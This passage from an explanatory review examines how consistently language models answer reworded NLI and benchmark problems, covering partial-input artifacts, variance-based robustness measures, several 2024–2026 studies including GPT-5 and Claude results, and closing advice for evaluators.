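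The two groups only roughly separate problems with artifacts from those without. With two possible labels, the update-only model will sometimes be right by luck, so the "likely" group includes problems without artifacts. The "unlikely" group may also contain artifacts that appear only when a model sees the context. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found some of these in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, it solved 15% of the problems it had previously failed. In one of these problems, the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying, and the added noun was "camera". The most similar training examples, which included children smiling at cameras, were labeled "contradiction". The model chose the same label, which was correct, even though "camera" would not help a person reason about the problem.

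A successful partial-input baseline shows that a model could do well without the context, but not that a model given the context ignores it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore context, using 600 problems likely to contain artifacts, half from SNLI and half from δ-SNLI. They kept the target sentence and edited the context so that the right answer changed. For example, "Blackout curtains cover the windows" weakens the hypothesis that a concert is at night, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it is during the day.

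A model relying only on the update would give the same answer to the original and edited problems, and so get the edited one wrong. A full-input RoBERTa model got about 75% of the edited δ-SNLI problems right. On SNLI, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of edit, but only 42% when the edit made a possible hypothesis certain. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". Their results make it less likely that RoBERTa was simply matching words in the update, although artifacts may still have influenced some of its answers.

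### Do artifacts survive paraphrasing?

The 2024 paper also argues that most artifacts the update-only model can detect disappear when people paraphrase the updates. It cites the model's accuracy in the "likely" group, which fell from 100% on the original updates to between 77% and 82% on the paraphrases, or 54 to 59% after correction for sampling.

The starting figure is 100% because the researchers put a problem in this group only if the model got the original right. Some of those right answers were luck, so accuracy would probably fall on new wordings even if every real artifact survived. The "unlikely" group started at 0% for the same reason and rose to between 21% and 29%. Across the groups, the update-only model gave a paraphrase the same label as the original between 71% and 82% of the time. This would be about 50% if paraphrasing removed every cue and left the model guessing evenly,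 so the uncorrected figures suggest that many cues survived.

The corrected figures of 54 to 59% may not measure accuracy within the "likely" group, though they seem to support the paper's claim much better. In δ-SNLI, they are 54.6% for the "likely" group and 6.9% for the "unlikely" group, a total of 61.5%. The totals for δ-ATOMIC and δ-SOCIAL are 62.2% and 67.3%. These totals are plausible scores for an update-only model on an entire test set. In the 2022 study, a smaller RoBERTa model scored 65% on δ-SNLI from the updates alone. The team may have divided each group's weighted correct answers by the total weight of both groups instead of the group's own weight. The paper does not give enough detail to confirm this, but this possibility makes 77 to 82% the safer estimate.

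This problem weakens the claim that paraphrasing removes most artifacts, but it does not undermine the main result of the artifact test, which depends on the full-input model's consistency.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The last experiments examined how consistency changes during training. To study pretraining, the researchers compared five versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fine-tuned all five on the same data. The version with the least pretraining had only 45 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), while the others had 125 million, so its lower scores could come partly from its smaller size.

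Accuracy and P_C both rose with every increase in pretraining. Up to 100 million tokens, P_C rose more than the gain in accuracy alone would explain, so PVAP fell. After that, PVAP stayed roughly constant.

P_C can rise even if PVAP stays constant. If PVAP stays at 40% while accuracy improves from 70% to 80%, P_C rises from 83% to 87% because there is less variance overall. The recovery rate, which is the share of errors that would disappear with rewording, also rises from 28% to 32%. Beyond 100 million tokens, more pretraining therefore made RoBERTa more accurate and more consistent, but it did not make the remaining errors less dependent on phrasing.

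The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training examples for each part of the defeasible dataset. Accuracy rose with more examples, as expected, but consistency (P_C) fell. Models trained on 5% or less of the examples gave the same answer to every problem, so their accuracy was about 50% and their consistency was nearly perfect.

A model that always gives the same answer classifies all paraphrases of an update the same way. Once it learns to separate strengtheners from weakeners, it can classify two paraphrases of the same update differently. The fall in P_C is therefore largely a sign that the model has started doing the task. It doesn't mean that fine-tuning damaged an understanding of paraphrases that the model had relied on before.

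Models given less data also received less training, because each model went through its examples twice, in batches of 64. For δ-ATOMIC, the smallest dataset, training on 1% of the examples updated the model's parameters only about ten times, compared with nearly 900 times for the full set. More passes through the small samples might have taught those models to distinguish between problems, in which case their consistency would probably have fallen sooner.

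Srikanth and colleagues suggest that consistency might rise again with still more fine-tuning data, or if the data included machine-written paraphrases. They did not test either possibility.

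## Do the findings hold for newer models, and how should robustness be tested?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), two of the 2024 paper's three authors, returned to defeasible NLI with newer models and the same formula in *NLI under the Microscope*. But they varied the context in which a model had to judge a fact, not the phrasing of a problem, so their results do not repeat the 2024 test.

Srikanth and Rudinger split the hypotheses in δ-SNLI into single facts, called atoms, and identified the atom that each update affects most. If the hypothesis is that a man in an orange vest stands on a dock, an update about purple yarn bears on the color of the vest, while one about folded legs bears on whether he is standing. The 1,761 problems they analyzed tested only 349 distinct facts. Inferential consistency is the probability that a model gets two problems about the same fact both right or both wrong.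 GPT-4o scored 88.7% and Llama-3-8B 74.5%. For example, every model inferred that some people are tall when the problem described men who can easily touch the top of a train, but several failed to when it described hikers whose long legs step across several logs at once.

These scores follow largely from accuracy. GPT-4o solved 92.6% of the full problems, above the human score of 83.6%, and at that accuracy its consistency could hardly fall below 86%. The share of variance within groups, the equivalent of PVAP, is roughly 80% for all eight models. The groups average only five problems, and correcting for their small size would bring the share close to 100%. Whether a model solves one problem about a fact is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will solve another. RoBERTa's PVAP for paraphrases of δ-SNLI problems was only 38%, so changing the context is a much harder test than changing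 the words. The groups can also mix strengtheners and weakeners, in which case a model that favors one label will be right on part of a group and wrong on the rest. On paraphrases, the same bias makes the model look consistent.

### Typos, formatting and machine paraphrases

For newer models, the closest match to the 2024 analysis is *Brittlebench* (2026), by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta and two universities. They altered the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They then split the variance in correctness exactly as Srikanth and colleagues did, into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and for over a quarter in the commercial ones.

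These shares combine paraphrases with changes such as typos, extra spaces and added quotation marks, so they are not estimates of PVAP. The next table separates the types of change for five of the eight models. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Machine paraphrases |
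|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Typos and formatting changes caused most of the drop in scores. The typos were heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of being misspelled by default. Paraphrases lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 was the exception, but the researchers ran it with very little of its internal reasoning and warn that their results understate what it can do. But reasoning may not help much. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss from the worst word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

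GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues caution that this may have made the questions easier. A language model tends to make wording more uniform, and the tested models may be biased toward text written by another model. This fits the 2024 result that RoBERTa was usually less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine ones. The small drops in the last column are therefore weak evidence that Claude or Llama would handle human paraphrases as well.

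Many answers can also change even when accuracy drops only slightly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on machine paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks of meaning. On SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across each question's wordings. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, that most common result differed from the result on the original. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings and wrong on others for about 15% of the questions. One of the two checks required the original and the paraphrase to entail each other, so these rates probably understate the effect of the looser paraphrases in ParaNLU.

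### Is the sensitivity a scoring artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when they scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct.

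This is a serious problem for studies that use rigid scoring, and it may explain some of Brittlebench's formatting results. Extra quotation marks could lead a model to write a correct answer in a form the scorer doesn't recognize. But it does not explain the 2024 results for RoBERTa and the other fine-tuned models, because they choose one of two class labels directly and produce no written answer for a scorer to misread. The studies also differ in that Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around a question, while Srikanth and colleagues reworded the content of the problem.

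A model's average accuracy can also stay the same across templates while its results on individual questions change. For example, it could solve a different half of the questions under every template and still score 50% each time. Hua and colleagues also had people score the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all 12 templates led to the same result, right or wrong, for only 52% of the questions, compared with 68% on MATH and 86% on ARC-Challenge.

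They also report Fleiss's kappa across the templates, which ranges from 0.67 to 0.79 on the six benchmarks, and treat it as evidence of stability. For right-or-wrong scores, this statistic can be converted directly into a share of variance. Kappa compares the observed agreement between pairs of templates with the agreement expected by chance. The observed agreement is 1 − 2·VAP, and the chance agreement is 1 − 2A(1 − A), so:

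Kappa = (2A(1 − A) − 2·VAP) / (2A(1 − A)) = 1 − PVAP

Here VAP measures the effect of templates, not paraphrases, and kappa already includes the correction for small buckets. The human-scored data therefore imply that templates account for 21% of the variance on MATH and SimpleQA and 33% on GPQA. These figures are imprecise because each benchmark has only 50 questions, but they suggest that better scoring removes most of the swings in average accuracy and leaves a substantial share of the variance within questions.

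### Does robustness simply follow from performance?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust to rewording as they master a task, so there may be little reason to measure robustness separately. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They ran each example in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings of the prompt with different numbers of solved examples, random noise and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure across models and datasets.

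Arithmetic explains only part of that relationship. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in every configuration for 81 to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had been spread randomly across reviews, that second figure would have been only 33 to 54%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular reviews.

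But raw consistency can rise with accuracy even if PVAP stays the same, as happened with RoBERTa beyond 100 million tokens of pretraining. So a strong link between performance and agreement doesn't show that phrasing matters less to the remaining errors.

The six datasets also range from film reviews, where average accuracy was 97%, to GPQA, where it was 45%. Accuracy is bound to predict much of the variation in robustness across such a range, but it is less reliable for choosing between two models on one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss had accuracies within a point of each other, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller on 56%.

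Romanou and colleagues conclude the opposite, that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". Their measure divides by total variance, which removes much of its arithmetic link with accuracy, and their sample includes two commercial models. Paraphrasing reduced GPT-5's accuracy more than that of any open-weight model, even though GPT-5 was highly accurate on the unaltered questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models and warn against extending their results to such models.

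A larger study of paraphrases supports a limited version of the performance argument. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on over 50,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five machine paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15 to 30% of the questions in each benchmark. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency correlated at 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, partly because some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording. High accuracy is therefore a reasonable sign that a capable model will usually keep its answer when a question is reworded, but it doesn't measure how many of the model's errors depend on phrasing.

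### Separating rewording from random sampling

A fine-tuned classifier such as RoBERTa always gives the same answer to the same input. Today's language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem in every phrasing, the variance within that problem is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The formula for VAP would count all of it as variance due to paraphrasing, although the phrasing has no effect.

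Repeated runs solve this problem. Let p be the chance that a model solves one particular phrasing, and θ the average of p over all phrasings of the problem. The variance within the problem then has two parts:

θ(1 − θ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first part comes from phrasing and the second from random sampling. Two runs of the same phrasing differ with probability 2E[p(1 − p)], and two runs of different phrasings differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ). The variance due to phrasing is half the difference between these rates. For example, if results differ 6% of the time between identical prompts and 14% of the time between paraphrases, the variance is 0.04 from phrasing and 0.03 from sampling. Calculating VAP from single runs would give 0.07, nearly doubling the apparent effect of phrasing.

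Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe their share as an upper bound. Setting a model to always choose its most probable word removes most of the randomness, but *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same wording under this setting still differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. With ordinary random sampling, two different wordings disagreed more often than two samples of the same wording in every combination of model and benchmark except a small Llama model on SimpleQA. That model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for either kind of disagreement. Rewording therefore has an effect of its own in these models, but single runs exaggerate it.

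The balance can be very different in other tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas and random sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and sampling 34%.

### Evidence on newer models

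Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report some of the most detailed results for GPT-5 in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept the meaning but led another model to answer incorrectly. They then counted how often GPT-5 failed on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly.

| Factual questions from | GPT-5 fails on one paraphrase | GPT-5 fails on at least one of five |
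|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, failed on 38 to 50% of single paraphrases in the same test. GPT-5 was far more robust, but about a quarter of its correct answers on SimpleQuestions failed in at least one of five attempts.

These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. The instructions to the paraphrasing model suggested confusing constructions such as double negatives and archaic language. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. For TruthfulQA, the automatic judge accepted 87% of the paraphrases as equivalent, while people who checked a sample accepted 83%. That gap of about four percentage points matters because GPT-5 failed on only 6% of single paraphrases, and a changed question is especially likely to produce a "wrong" answer. Yu and colleagues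 also started only from correct answers, so they couldn't measure how many of GPT-5's errors a new phrasing would fix.

They tested whether training on machine-written paraphrases might make models more consistent, which Srikanth and colleagues had suggested but left open. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every new paraphrase rose from 6% to 17%. The share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 38% to 35%, so the model became more consistent but could not answer more of the questions. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, not with a version fine-tuned on the original wordings, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the task.

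GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and published tests of 2026 models on human-paraphrased reasoning problems are hard to find. *AlienBench* (2026) includes hand-written rewordings, but only of one creative prompt about a creature on another planet. The researchers ranked models by the novelty of their answers to the original prompt and to each of five rewordings. The rank correlations between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Human rewording can thus still change how models compare, but a creative prompt has no correct answer, so it can't be used to calculate P_C or PVAP. It is still unclear whether the strongest current models would repeat RoBERTa's pattern on ParaNLU.

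### Advice for evaluators

An evaluator needs at least two phrasings of each problem to estimate PVAP, and should pair only different phrasings to avoid bias when each problem has few phrasings. Adding many more phrasings makes the accuracy figure only slightly more precise. If PVAP is 40%, using five phrasings of every problem instead of one reduces the standard error of accuracy by about 18%, while using five times as many problems would reduce it by 55%. The main reason to collect more phrasings is to find rare failures. A worst-case rate should always be reported with the number of phrasings tested.

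People should write some of the paraphrases while looking at the whole problem. They can vary the wording in ways that paraphrasing models tend to avoid, and comparing results on human and machine paraphrases would show how far the machine paraphrases can be trusted. Other people should then solve the reworded problems without seeing the intended answers. This would catch paraphrases that changed the correct answer and provide the human baseline that ParaNLU lacks.

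Each phrasing also needs repeated runs if the model's answers can vary. Wang found that when two models are compared, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs can make a small difference detectable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that more phrasings and runs do not average away the effects of a fixed temperature or scoring method. Evaluators should therefore repeat part of the test with other temperatures and scoring methods and report how much the results change.

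A report that gives both accuracy and PVAP lets readers calculate P_C and the recovery rate, which show how often answers change and how many errors a new phrasing would correct. How much sensitivity to phrasing is acceptable depends on the use. For a leaderboard, rewording matters if it changes the order of the models. Lunardi and colleagues found that it mostly did not among 34 models of very different ability, with rank correlations above 0.9. But Romanou and colleagues found that a single change, of any type, altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A small gap between neighboring models is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, unless the gap persists across phrasings.

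Medical use calls for a much stricter limit on changed answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that four AI systems that answer questions about pathology images changed 8 to 23% of their answers when researchers paraphrased the questions, though accuracy did not detectably change. The paper calls this instability "disqualifying" in a clinic, where the same case must lead to the same diagnosis. Evaluators of clinical systems should set a maximum rate at which correct answers become wrong after rewording, and measure that rate with questions phrased by the clinicians who will use the system.
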